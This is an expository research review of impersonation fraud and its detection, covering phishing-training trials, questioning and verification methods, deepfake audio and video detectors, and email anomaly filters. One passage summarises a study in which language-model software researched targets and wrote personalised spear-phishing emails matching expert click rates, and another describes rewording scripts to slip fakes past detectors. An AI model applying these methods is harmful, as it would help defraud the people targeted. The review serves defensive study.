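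| Subject of the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Login account | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared documents (three emails) | 9.0% to 9.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

The hospital system randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Employees in the training groups who clicked saw a page of advice or an exercise, while those in the control group saw only an error message. The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. Failure rates for the most and least effective emails differed by 29 points, about 17 times as much.

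How recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course also made no difference. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who did not click until the eighth email.

The pattern fits the idea behind premise alignment. Employees expect to hear about vacation rules and dress codes from their employer, so a message about either gives them little reason to suspect fraud. Emails about passwords are a familiar form of phishing, which may be why so few people clicked on them. But alignment can't explain the whole pattern, since benefits enrolment is also an ordinary staff matter and attracted a quarter as many clicks as the vacation policy. The emails also differed in appearance, timing and how much employees cared about the subject. A better test would keep the design of one email constant and change only the request.

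Training had a small effect partly because people received so little of it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who did not. Ho, Mirian and colleagues think the exercise itself probably helped, because completing a page of static advice had no such benefit. But the interactive exercises took more effort to finish, so people who finished them may have been more careful to begin with.

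Even a reliable improvement of this size would not protect a whole firm. Suppose a phishing email goes to all sixty employees of Ana's firm, and each has a 10% chance of clicking. If they act independently, the chance that nobody clicks is about 0.2%. Training that reduced each person's chance of clicking to 8.3% would raise the chance that nobody clicks to about 0.6%.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues also describe earlier research in which trained employees did no better than those who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again. This fits Wash's finding that the hard part is remembering that phishing exists, since a warning alone can remind people of that.

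A randomised field trial shows what employees do when they are busy and not expecting a test at that moment, which interviews and most laboratory studies cannot show. This trial measured only clicks on fake emails, so it provides no false-alarm rate. Training could reduce clicks simply by making people ignore unfamiliar messages, including genuine ones. Clicking a link to read about vacation days is also a much smaller step than sending sixty tax forms to a private address.

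AI can make a request fit its target without a criminal doing the research. In 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested this on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Their software searched for public information about each target and wrote a personal email based on it. Among people sent these emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. Only 12% clicked the link in generic phishing emails. These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 25 people, but the AI models tested are now old, and current ones would probably do at least as well. The results may not apply to calls using cloned voices, because a caller can respond to the target's doubts and the target has less time to think.

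### Asking questions that an honest person can answer more easily

Ana can question the caller as well as listen, but this does not automatically help. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which people who have seen someone question a speaker are more likely to believe the answers but no better at telling lies from truths. This may be one reason it was useful, in the alleged American fraud, to have a false lawyer who could answer an employee's questions.

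The choice of question makes a large difference. Blair, Clare and Levine (2013), in *Diagnostic Utility*, compared ways of questioning students about cheating in the trivia game. In one experiment, which Buckley and Fränz repeated with 52 officers, judges watched interviews based on three sets of questions. The first set included "Did cheating occur when I left the room?" and "Why should I believe you?" The second mixed general questions about the game with direct ones about cheating. For the third, students had to name the questions they got right, explain how they knew each answer and predict what their partner would say about cheating.

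| Judges | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Blair and colleagues) | 39% | 67% | 73% |
| Experts (Blair and colleagues) | 29% | 64% | 72% |
| Officers (Buckley and Fränz) | 36% | 55% | 70% |

With the first set, all three groups did worse than guessing. An honest student has no better answer to "Why should I believe you?" than a cheat does, so the judges may have relied on demeanour and been misled by it. Someone who really knew a difficult answer can more easily explain how they knew it. Among the officers, interrogation experience made no significant difference to accuracy.

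But each set used only four interviews, two with cheats and two with honest students, and the students were different in each set, so some of the difference may come from the students rather than the questions. Showing the same tapes to officers tested whether the result held for new judges, but the liars were still the same people.

Accuracy can be even higher when an expert does the questioning. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes an experiment in which a professional interrogator questioned 33 students and identified all four cheats. In a second experiment, five US federal agents questioned 89 students and were right between 94.7% and 100% of the time. Students who watched the recordings were right 92.7% of the time in the first experiment and 93.6% in the second.

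Most of this success came from confessions. All four cheats in the first experiment confessed, and so did the culprits in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating in the second, with no false confessions in either. A viewer who believed every confession and denial would have been right about everyone in the first experiment and about 93% of the students in the second. Calling everyone honest would have been right for 88% of the students in the first. The experiments show that a skilled questioner can get students to admit cheating, but a criminal on the phone has much more to lose and can hang up.

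*Active Deception Detection* (2014) likewise distinguishes merely asking questions, which works about as well as watching passively, from methods based on evidence or on obtaining a confession, which can work very well. One such method is the strategic use of evidence, in which the questioner asks about something without revealing a fact they already know about it. For example, Ana could ask Martin whether he has cleared his request with the payroll manager. She knows that the manager left in spring but doesn't say so, because that would make the question useless. If he says yes, she has a strong reason to end the call.

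### Verification questions and code words

A verification question takes this further because Ana knows the right answer in advance. But many traditional security questions have answers that an impostor can easily guess and the real person struggles to remember.

In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2015), Joseph Bonneau, Elie Bursztein and colleagues at Google analysed hundreds of millions of answers to the security questions that Google asked people who had lost access to their accounts. An attacker had a 19.7% chance of guessing an English-speaking user's favourite food on the first try, yet 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their own answers when they needed them. Some users had given false answers to be safer, but many of them chose the same false answers, which made guessing easier.

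Suppose Ana asks a question that an impostor answers correctly 20% of the time and the real person 60% of the time, roughly matching Google's figures. An impostor is then twice as likely as the real person to answer wrongly (80% versus 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2) and a third as likely to answer correctly (a ratio of one third). The table compares this question with a hypothetical one about something recent and private, which 1% of impostors and 90% of real people can answer. In both cases, an odd request has already raised the probability of fraud to 6%.

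| Question | Probability of fraud after a wrong answer | After a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional security question | 11% | 2% |
| Recent private detail | 37% | 0.07% |

The second question is much better, and the question that exposed the fake Ferrari executive, about a recommended book, was of this kind. Still, 0.07% is about one in 1,500, far above the one in 50,000 that is enough to justify a callback for a $1 million payment, so even a correct answer to a good question should not replace the callback.

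A criminal who has read Martin's email may also know private details, such as which book he recommended and what he calls Ana. An impostor can even message the real Martin in Ana's name, ask him her question, and repeat his reply to her. And Ana must choose a detail that the real Martin noticed, since he may not remember a conversation that mattered only to her.

The FBI recommends that relatives agree on a code word, which saves them from having to think of a question under pressure. The word need not appear in any email or public profile, so it would probably stop most criminals who know a relative only from social media. It fails if someone writes it in a hacked chat, says it within earshot of others or gives it to an impostor who asks, "What was our word again?" A frightened grandchild may also forget it in a real emergency. Calling back would then take only a few minutes, but a family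 that treats a missing code word as proof of fraud may abandon someone who needs help.

Some questions expose impostors who are afraid to answer them. North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in 2025 that one of his favourite interview questions for exposing them was how fat Kim Jong Un is. He said the applicants end the call at once because insulting the country's leader is too dangerous for them.

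This question does not depend on secret knowledge, so an impostor could not pass by looking up the answer online. But it can catch only people who fear the North Korean government, and it is now so well known that an applicant could prepare an evasive reply or get permission to give a rude one. A genuine applicant may also find it offensive and leave, especially if the interviewer asks it only of people who look Korean. Meyers does not report how many genuine applicants reacted in the same way, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from this account.

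Asking applicants about the town where they claim to live is less insulting, and an employer can ask everyone. The question works best if answering it requires having been there, because an applicant on a video call can look up the name of the main street while pretending to think.

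## Automatic detectors tested with and without the words

A journalist who receives a recording of a politician cannot verify the speaker's identity by asking the recorded speaker questions. Software can examine the sound or picture, and some recent programs also use a transcript and public information about the speaker. Researchers have tested both kinds of software on thousands of recordings, which makes it possible to study how much the words help detection.

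### Fakes that people shared online

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. The material came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and later the public. Some of it turned out to be genuine. The researchers ran nine freely available detectors, three for each medium, and compared the results with those on the older collections that the detectors' developers had used:

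| Medium | AUC on the developers' test collections | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Audio | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.58 |
| Images | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.56 |

Detectors that had looked nearly perfect now performed close to the level of random guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The older collections contain many fakes from outdated generators, and a detector can do well on them by learning differences that newer fakes do not share.

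Retraining the audio detectors on 60% of the new collection greatly improved their accuracy, which reached 82% to 86% on the rest. The December 2024 versions of the best commercial detectors correctly classified 89% of audio clips, 82% of images and 78% of videos. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) later raised the accuracy of one of the free image detectors to 81% just by choosing its training settings more carefully, so part of the gap between free and commercial detectors came from how well the testers had tuned the free ones.

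The best commercial audio detector was 89% accurate, but it would not help Ana much. It caught 84% of the fakes, and its other scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the genuine clips. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 11, a little better than the 8 in the earlier payment example. If one call in 1,000 were fake, only about 1% of the alarms would be right. The false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary calls, since people mostly submitted recordings that had already puzzled them.

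The retrained audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, where they missed many more fakes. They were also about 7% less accurate on clips in languages other than English.

To score the detectors, the researchers first had to determine which items were fake, and they relied heavily on evidence from outside the recordings. Seven labellers looked for the original source, searched the web for the quoted words, consulted fact-checkers and checked for signs such as lips that did not match the speech. If the sources did not show whether an audio clip was fake, the labellers called it fake only when it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. Those audible signs could include statements implausible for the speaker.

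So which clips counted as fake depended partly on a content cue, even though the software being tested ignores content. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also makes the commercial detectors look more accurate than they are, because a doubtful clip that fooled nearly all of them could not be included in the test as a fake.

### Videos that have passed through several apps

In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detectors on videos processed to simulate reposting. They compressed 10,000 videos, 70% of them fake or altered with AI, between 1 and 20 times each, using settings measured on services such as WhatsApp and TikTok. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos, the best detector caught 14% of the fakes. The detector with the highest AUC, 0.69, caught 1.3%, hardly more than flagging 1% of videos at random would catch.

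Compression caused much of the decline in detection performance. One detector's AUC fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five rounds of compression, because compression discards the fine detail in which generators leave traces. Another detector's AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression, because the generators and subjects were new to it.

A speaker's words survive compression as long as listeners can still make them out. Forwarding a fake speech through five apps may remove every trace a signal detector could find, but an out-of-character statement in it is still just as odd.

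The test was harsher than ordinary reposting because Liu and colleagues also changed the playback speed of 40% of the videos and cropped 30%, partly to remove clues that human viewers might use. When 225 volunteers judged 22 of the clips, they were right 55% of the time, the same score they would have got by calling every clip fake. Many of the videos show crimes, disasters and wars and do not impersonate anyone in particular.

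Seven of the 18 detectors were built on models that can also describe a scene in words, so they might in principle notice something implausible in it. Most of these seven labelled nearly everything as genuine. Liu and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining fine traces, movement and meaning. Their results are good evidence that detectors need another source of information, but they don't show that current software can use meaning.

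Other recent tests found similar drops. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), accuracy fell from 99% on a well-known laboratory collection to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. People who post videos add subtitles, stickers and skin-smoothing filters, which laboratory collections lack. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites audits that tested commercial tools on political deepfakes, with similar results.

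High laboratory scores may not have measured forensic skill. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, took general-purpose models that had learned the structure of images, video or sound without training on fakes. They added only a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's features. The probes performed nearly as well as purpose-built detectors in all three media. If such a simple method nearly solves a test, the fakes in it probably differ from the genuine items in ways that a careful forger would avoid.

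### Speech detectors in 2026

Chou, Zhu and Koppisetti (2026), in *ICLAD*, tried to improve deepfake speech detection with an audio language model, which takes sound and text as input and answers in text. Two of the three work for Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection. They started with a specialised detector that had generalised better than four others in their comparison. A program sent new clips that resembled the detector's training material to that detector, and the rest to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

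For each clip it judged, Gemini received ten similar clips with the right answers. It also received explanations that it had written earlier, by arguing that each example was real, arguing that it was fake, and then reconciling the two arguments with the truth. The table shows the share of clips judged correctly:

| Collection | Specialised detector alone | With the audio language model |
|---|---|---|
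| ASVspoof 2021 (studio speech) | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| MLAAD (scripted speech) | 80.0% | 59.3% |
| In-the-Wild | 69.1% | 77.8% |
| SpoofCeleb | 50.1% | 66.8% |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 50.0% | 55.0% |

The language model improved results on the three collections of real-world speech and worsened them on the other two. Even with the language model, accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024 was only five points above guessing. The comparison also favours the language model, because half of its pool of examples came from the collection being tested, while the specialised detector was not retrained on that collection. However, the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is old, and a current one might do better.

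Its explanations were mostly about the manner of speaking. It called one fake too smooth, with no "um" and mechanically regular pauses, and it accepted a genuine clip partly because of audible breaths. These cues are sensible for conversation, but people reading from a script hesitate less, which helps to explain the poor result on MLAAD. A managing director reading a prepared statement could sound equally suspicious. Human listeners found that 10% of 120 explanations mentioned features that were not in the recording.

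### Rewording a script to get past a sound detector

A signal detector doesn't analyze meaning, but word choice still affects it because different words have different sounds. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What You Read Isn’t What You Hear*, tested whether a forger could exploit this. Their system, TAPAS, replaces words in a script with others of similar meaning while keeping the voice and speech software the same.

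In tests of several pairings of a free detector with a synthetic voice, rewording the fakes made the detector miss more than 60% of those it had previously caught. One commercial detector's accuracy on fake speech fell to 32%. A second detector's accuracy barely fell, partly because it tended to label everything fake, including genuine speech.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Most freely available detectors of fake speech are trained on a collection of clips published in 2019, in which the fake clips have slightly longer and less predictable transcripts than the genuine ones. A detector trained on it may learn to treat the sound of certain kinds of sentence as a sign that a clip is fake.

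An attacker has to try many versions of a script on the detector, so a company can make the attack harder by hiding the detector's scores from outsiders. The results come from a deliberate search for weak points and do not show how often ordinary wording lets a fake through. When the researchers swapped one word at random, at most 5.7% of the clips got past one of the better free detectors.

Rewording does much less to hide what the speaker wants. The false Martin might say "staff" instead of "employees" and get past the software, but he would still be asking Ana for sixty tax forms.

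### Giving a detector the transcript and the news

Gao, Postiglione and colleagues (2026), in *Context and Transcripts Improve Detection of Deepfake Audios of Public Figures*, built a detector that uses more than the sound. They call it CADD, for context-based audio deepfake detection, and it works in five steps:

1. Speech-recognition software writes a transcript of the recording.
2. A program collects facts about the supposed speaker from Wikidata, a public database, along with up to ten news articles and ten Reddit posts from before the recording appeared.
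3. A language model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program combines these lists and compresses the result to 100 numbers.
4. An existing deepfake detector, without its final layer, turns the sound into another list of numbers.
5. A neural network joins the two lists and gives the probability that the recording is fake.

The network learns the last step from labelled recordings, without being instructed to look for contradictions between the words and the speaker's known views. It may learn to detect these contradictions, but it may equally learn any other difference between the fake and genuine recordings.

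The main test used 255 deepfakes of public figures, most of which came from more than 70 journalists, and 255 genuine recordings. The researchers trained on 70% of these and tested on 20%, or about 100 clips. For comparison, they ran 71 detectors that used only the sound: 22 versions of four specialised deepfake detectors and 49 versions of seven general-purpose classifiers.

Their overall score averages three measures: the AUC, 100% minus the equal error rate, and the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They report a best score of 87.43 with sound alone and 96.05 with the transcript and context. But by their formula, the detector that reached 96.05 scored 89.7 with sound alone, so it improved by about 6 points, not the roughly 9 points between the two reported scores.

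The AUCs of the four leading specialised detectors show which information helped:

| Detector | Sound alone | With transcript | With context | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 0.929 | 0.882 | 0.985 | 0.989 |
| LCNN | 0.952 | 0.899 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| MesoNet | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.966 | 0.983 |
| SpecRNet | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.978 | 0.980 |

Adding only the transcript made two of the detectors worse, while adding only the context produced most of the improvement. Context also produced most of the improvement across the 22 specialised versions, whose average score was 82.0 with sound alone, 85.3 with the transcript added, 93.9 with the context added and 94.7 with both.

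### Finding a contradiction or recognising a frequent target

If Ana knew everything about Martin but could not hear what the caller was asking for, she could not notice that the request was odd. A detector with context but no transcript is in nearly the same position. Some versions used sound features from a speech-recognition model, which may carry traces of the words, but context also helped RawNet3, which works directly on the raw sound. So most of the improvement from context probably did not come from noticing contradictions.

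The choice of recordings suggests another explanation. The genuine clips came from dead public figures, whereas many deepfakes imitate living ones, so news, Reddit posts and Wikidata would make it easy to tell the two groups apart. Most of the fakes are also from 2023 and 2024, while the genuine clips go back to 2009, and the news service that Gao and colleagues used is less reliable for earlier years. At least a quarter of the clips had no news articles, and a missing article may have indicated that a clip was old and therefore genuine. The paper also does not describe keeping speakers separate between training and testing for this collection, so some of the same people may have appeared in both.

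Gao and colleagues made a second collection in which both the fake and the genuine clips are of dead people. A language model wrote the fake speeches, half of them things the person would say and half things the person would not. On this collection, adding context alone lowered the AUC of three of the four leading detectors. A detector needs both the words and the context to find a contradiction between them, yet adding both beat adding the transcript alone for only one of the four detectors. This is weak evidence against the method, because the AUCs with sound alone were already 0.97 or higher and could hardly improve.

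Better evidence for the method comes from a collection of 257,440 clips of 206 dead people, with no person in both the training and test sets. Adding context alone raised the four AUCs by 0.006 to 0.017, and adding context with the transcript raised them by 0.009 to 0.046. The method therefore seems to help a little even with speakers who were not in its training data. But the language model that wrote the fake speeches was instructed to match each person's views and times, so contradictions are again unlikely to explain the gain. The test set also covers only about 41 people, which makes the result less certain than the number of clips suggests.

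The researchers illustrate CADD with a fake recording in which the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani offers free investment advice. RawNet3 gave a 19% probability that the recording was fake from the sound alone, and 98% with context. When the researchers removed a news article about an earlier scam that had used a deepfake of Ambani, the probability fell only to 96%, which they take as a sign that CADD draws on varied information. But a network that had only learned to rate recordings of living businessmen as probably fake would give the same result.

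It is reasonable to use such knowledge. If criminals often imitate Ambani, an investment advertisement in his voice deserves more suspicion than one in an unknown accountant's voice. But this knowledge changes the prior odds in Bayes' rule and is not a content cue, and it would also raise suspicion of a genuine interview with Ambani. Researchers could check which kind of knowledge CADD uses by testing it on genuine and fake recordings of the same living people from the same months. If it had learned only who is often targeted, it would flag many of the genuine recordings as fake.

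CADD also withstood tampering better than the leading sound-only detectors. The researchers altered the recordings in 23 ways, such as adding noise, compressing them or changing their speed. The sound-only detectors' scores fell by 8.2% on average (3.67% according to the paper's conclusion), and CADD's fell by 0.71%. Some of this advantage is automatic, because altering a recording doesn't change a Wikidata entry, and a program that ignored the sound completely would lose almost nothing. It still helps in practice when reposting destroys the traces that other detectors need.

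CADD made larger errors on politicians than on other people, and smaller ones on entertainers. Gao and colleagues suggest that political speech is more complex and that fakes of entertainers tend to follow a few patterns, often promotions or scams. Political fakes range from satire to disinformation. If they are right, CADD works best where the fakes resemble one another, and less well on political speeches, where knowing the speaker's positions should help most.

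### Fakes that are too absurd to be a good test

Gao and colleagues object to the older In-the-Wild collection because its creators chose clips in which people "talk absurdly and out-of-character", such as Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. Any journalist could dismiss these clips without software. Most of the specialised detectors scored above 0.99 on the collection, and the researchers take this as a sign that it is too easy.

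Absurd words cannot be the whole reason, because a sound detector does not test whether Trump would read them aloud. The specialised detector in Chou and colleagues' test got only 69% of the same collection right. Gao and colleagues got better results because they trained their detectors on part of the collection. Its 11,816 fake clips come from only 219 source files, so pieces of the same file probably ended up in both the training and the test part, which would make the test easier.

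The objection applies more strongly to programs that read the transcript. They could score very well by learning that strange speeches are fake, then fail to detect a criminal who uses an ordinary script. As in the experiments with human viewers, a fair test needs both surprising genuine speeches and unsurprising fakes.

### The case for ignoring the words

Resemble AI, which makes both voice-cloning software and a detector, takes the opposite view. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector should judge only the sound. They write that EU privacy law allows a company that screens phone calls to process only the information it needs, and that detecting synthetic speech does not require knowing what callers say or who they are. They also consider it unfair for a detector to work less well for some groups of speakers.

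To test their own detector, they wrote 640 sentences, half of them ordinary business and half typical of fraud, such as urgent demands for payment. Eight people recorded each sentence. Eight voice-cloning programs, two of them made by Resemble, produced an equal number of fakes, for a total of 10,240 clips.

| | Ordinary sentences | Fraudulent sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 99.6% | 99.5% |
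| Genuine clips wrongly flagged | 3.1% | 2.9% |

The researchers decided in advance to count two groups as equivalent if the 99% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lay within two percentage points. The two kinds of sentence easily met this standard, as did men and women, younger and older speakers, and people from the eastern and western United States. But two points is a generous margin for a detector that is right 98.3% of the time. It misclassified 1.3% of the clips from eastern speakers and 2.3% of those from western speakers, nearly twice the rate.

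Equal accuracy also does not prove that wording has no effect on a detector. Müller and colleagues compared averages over hundreds of sentences, while Nguyen and colleagues searched for the particular words that would make a detector accept a fake. A detector could pass the first test and fail the second. The clips were clean, scripted recordings, so the error rates may be higher on a bad phone line.

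The table supports a different argument for keeping the two kinds of evidence separate. Ana can multiply the likelihood ratio of an odd request by that of an alarm only if the detector behaves the same way on odd and ordinary requests. This detector nearly does, with a likelihood ratio of about 33 for both. If an odd request had raised the probability of fraud to 6%, an alarm would raise it to about two thirds. With a combined program such as CADD, Ana could not tell whether a high score already reflected the oddness she had noticed, so she might count it twice.

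The privacy argument for ignoring the words is strongest for a phone company that screens other people's calls. It doesn't apply to a public speech, or to a request addressed to Ana, which she has to listen to anyway.

In *Towards Explicit Acoustic Evidence Perception in Audio LLMs for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) raise a technical objection to combining words and sound. Audio language models are trained mainly to interpret what people mean, and Guo and colleagues argue that this leads the models to accept fakes with natural-sounding content and miss small flaws in the sound. That would be a serious mistake, because a fraudster can have a machine read out a natural script.

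They tested two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Without special training, the versions had AUCs of 0.59 and 0.52. Chou and colleagues similarly found that audio language models without such training give nearly every clip the same label. After training, the smaller version had an AUC of about 0.99 on a test from the same collection but only 0.69 on a related collection published two years later.

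The researchers then also gave the model a picture of the sound's frequencies, to make small flaws easier to find. In their main version, accuracy on the first collection rose from 98.8% to 99.5%. On the later collection, accuracy stayed at 93.0% and the AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.67. If attention to meaning were the main reason for the poor result on the later collection, the picture should have helped there too. The experiment clearly shows that the model performs poorly on new material, but it is weaker evidence that the words are the cause.

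Both studies tested the models only on detecting whether a voice was synthetic. A model that does this poorly might still be good at judging whether Martin would ask for sixty tax forms.

### Recognising how a person moves and speaks

The work on mannerisms by Shruti Agarwal, Hany Farid and colleagues uses no transcript but depends on who the speaker is. Their 2020 system identifies the person in a video twice, once from the appearance of the face and once from its movements. A face swap combines the target's face with the impostor's movements, so the two identifications disagree.

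Matyáš Boháček and Farid applied the idea to Volodymyr Zelensky in 2022, after a deepfake showed him telling Ukrainians to surrender. They used more than eight hours of genuine video from four settings to model his facial movements and gestures, and later added vocal habits. The variety matters because people behave differently at a desk and on a stage, and a model built from only one of these settings might flag genuine videos from the other as fake.

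*Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) describes a more recent system that looks for unnatural patterns in facial biometrics, the measurements that face-recognition software uses. The system covers avatars and lip-sync deepfakes as well as face swaps.

Mannerisms ought to survive compression better than fine traces, since a tilt of the head is visible even in a poor copy. Checking mannerisms would suit some of Liu and colleagues' fakes, which put a new person into real footage and kept the original person's movements. But a generator trained on hours of the target's videos might reproduce the target's mannerisms too.

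The need for genuine footage also limits who such a model can protect. A president appears on video almost every day, while Martin may appear in only a few recorded meetings. His firm could record more of his meetings to build a model, but a criminal who stole the recordings could use them to make a better clone.

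## Email, phone and payment filters that learn what is normal

Few recordings of Martin exist, but he has sent thousands of emails, and the firm's mail server probably holds most of them. A filter can learn from these emails whom he writes to, when and in what style, and then measure how unusual a new message is.

### Turning "this is unlike Martin" into a number

Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2013) introduced COMPA, an early system that used this measurement to spot hijacked social media accounts. They extended it to the accounts of companies and news agencies in *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015).

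The system counts how often each habit occurs in an account's past messages. If 150 of Martin's 200 past emails came from his office computer and 50 from his phone, the average would be 100 per device. A new email from the computer would score 0 because the computer's count is above average. One from the phone would score 0.75, which is 1 minus the phone's 25% share. One from a device he had never used would score 1, the maximum.

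Links need a different rule, because many messages contain none. The filter gives a link to an unfamiliar site a score equal to the share of the sender's past messages that had no link. Such a link is very suspicious if Martin rarely sends links, but much less so if he sends several a day.

COMPA multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. A learning program sets the weights using messages already labelled as genuine or malicious. On Twitter, the application used to send the message, a channel cue, got the highest weight, at 3.3. The other weights were 1.4 for the person addressed, 0.96 for the site linked to, 0.88 for the hour, 0.58 for the language and 0.39 for the topic. The topic counted least partly because COMPA recognised topics only from hashtags.

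A profile can't distinguish fraud from a change of habit, such as Martin buying a new phone. Later filters therefore also check what the message asks for. Their designers still have to choose a threshold, and they can accept more false alarms if an alarm only makes Martin type in a code than if it blocks his email.

### Hijacked social media accounts

In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that an explosion at the White House had injured President Obama. The US stock market briefly fell by about 1%. According to Egele and colleagues, COMPA would have flagged the message because the hackers posted it through Twitter's website, while the agency's staff normally used a program called SocialFlow. The researchers also mention that the message lacked the usual link, but under the scoring rule they describe, a missing link always scores 0.

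This success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the threshold so that COMPA would catch this hack and three others. The false alarms at that threshold are more informative. COMPA checked the latest 100 messages from each of 78 well-known accounts. It flagged none from 28 of the accounts but 47 from the *Guardian*, probably because several people with different habits ran that account. The researchers conclude that popular accounts behave more consistently than ordinary ones. Most of the 78 did, but their average false-alarm rate was 5.4%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen Twitter users.

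In July 2013 the restaurant chain Chipotle faked a hack of its own account for publicity by posting twelve strange messages. Their content misled several news sites into believing the hack was real. COMPA would correctly have raised no alarm, because the messages matched the account's profile in almost every respect.

A 4% false-alarm rate is far too high for a network with millions of users. For ordinary accounts, COMPA therefore raised an alarm only if many accounts sent similar messages and enough of those messages broke their senders' habits. The required share was 77% in a group of ten messages and 10% in a group of 150. In 1.4 billion tweets from 2011, COMPA flagged 343,229 accounts this way, and 3.6% of those alarms were wrong. But the method can't catch a fraudster who sends a single message to one payroll office.

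### Emails from a stolen mailbox

If a criminal breaks into Martin's mailbox and writes to Ana from it, the address is genuine. *That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014) describes IdentityMailer, a system designed to catch such emails before they leave the sender's account. It checks hundreds of features, such as punctuation, small words like "although", the presence of a signature, the sending time and the recipients. It compares Martin's emails with his colleagues' to learn which habits set him apart. If a new email doesn't fit, the system runs a channel check by sending a code to Martin's phone and asking the sender to enter it.

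The researchers tested it on 126,075 emails from 148 employees of Enron, the energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. The table shows how often it would have asked genuine senders for a code:

| Emails the sender had already sent | Full profile | Writing style alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 8% (1 in 12) | 22% |
| At least 8,000 | 1.7% (1 in 58) | 9.8% |

With 1,000 past emails, the full profile caught about 90% of emails by other people, and with 8,000 it caught 96%. The researchers say office workers typically send 33 emails a day. Someone sending that many would have to type nearly three codes a day at the higher false-alarm rate and about one every two days at the lower rate.

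Style alone did much worse because emails are short. Earlier research suggested that software needs about 250 words to recognise an author reliably, and 78% of the Enron emails were shorter than that.

Stringhini and Thonnard also took 546 real phishing emails and changed them to imitate each employee. They sent the emails at the employee's busiest hour, addressed them to the employee's most frequent contact and used the employee's 20 most common words from the system's list. On average, only 8.4% more of the emails got through. For 65 of the 148 employees, the imitation made the emails easier to catch. A criminal with access to Martin's mailbox can see his frequent habits but not which of them his colleagues share.

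### Impersonated executives

Most criminals who pose as an executive use their own email address. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) describes BEC-Guard, a filter that the security company Barracuda Networks has run on customers' mail since 2017. BEC-Guard combines the sender's history with the request in two steps.

The first step checks only names and addresses. It flags an email if it carries an employee's name but comes from an address the employee doesn't normally use, or if replies would go to a different address. It also accounts for how common the name is, since an outsider may share a name like Jane Smith with an employee. The second step checks the flagged emails for suspicious links and wording typical of past frauds, such as "urgent response" or "need complete".

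The researchers trained BEC-Guard on half of a sample of 200 million emails from June 2018 and tested it on the other half. They had found 4,221 attacks in the sample, or about one in 47,000 emails.

| | First step alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks caught | 100% | 96.9% |
| Alarms that were right | 11.7% | 98.2% |
| Genuine emails flagged | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 5.3 million |

The last figure is probably too good, because the other two figures in the column imply about one false alarm in 2.7 million genuine emails if one email in 47,000 is an attack. That is still better than the designers' target of one in a million. They chose that target because a firm with 10,000 employees receives about a million emails a day, and they wanted it to see at most about one false alarm a day. Even at its best rate, IdentityMailer would ask staff at the same firm for about 5,700 unnecessary codes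 a day.

The figures also allow a rare comparison of two kinds of cue on real mail. A mismatch between name and address multiplies the odds of an attack by about 6,300, and suspicious wording or a suspicious link multiplies them by about another 410. Attacks are so rare that neither cue is enough alone. If the check for wording and links worked equally well on all email, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct without the mismatch check.

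Some false alarms came from former employees who wrote from private addresses to ask for their tax forms. If Ana gets such a request from an unknown address, the sender may therefore be honest, although a request for sixty forms is more suspicious than a request for one. The missed attacks included a request for gift cards, which no attack in the training data had asked for.

The 100% in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers searched for attacks using much the same assumptions about names and addresses as the first step. They also looked at five organisations that had reported missed attacks, where BEC-Guard had caught 60 attacks in the month of the report and missed five known ones. Two of the five impersonated outside business partners and one used the name "Accountant". The first step was not designed to detect either kind.

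### A million emails with a false invoice

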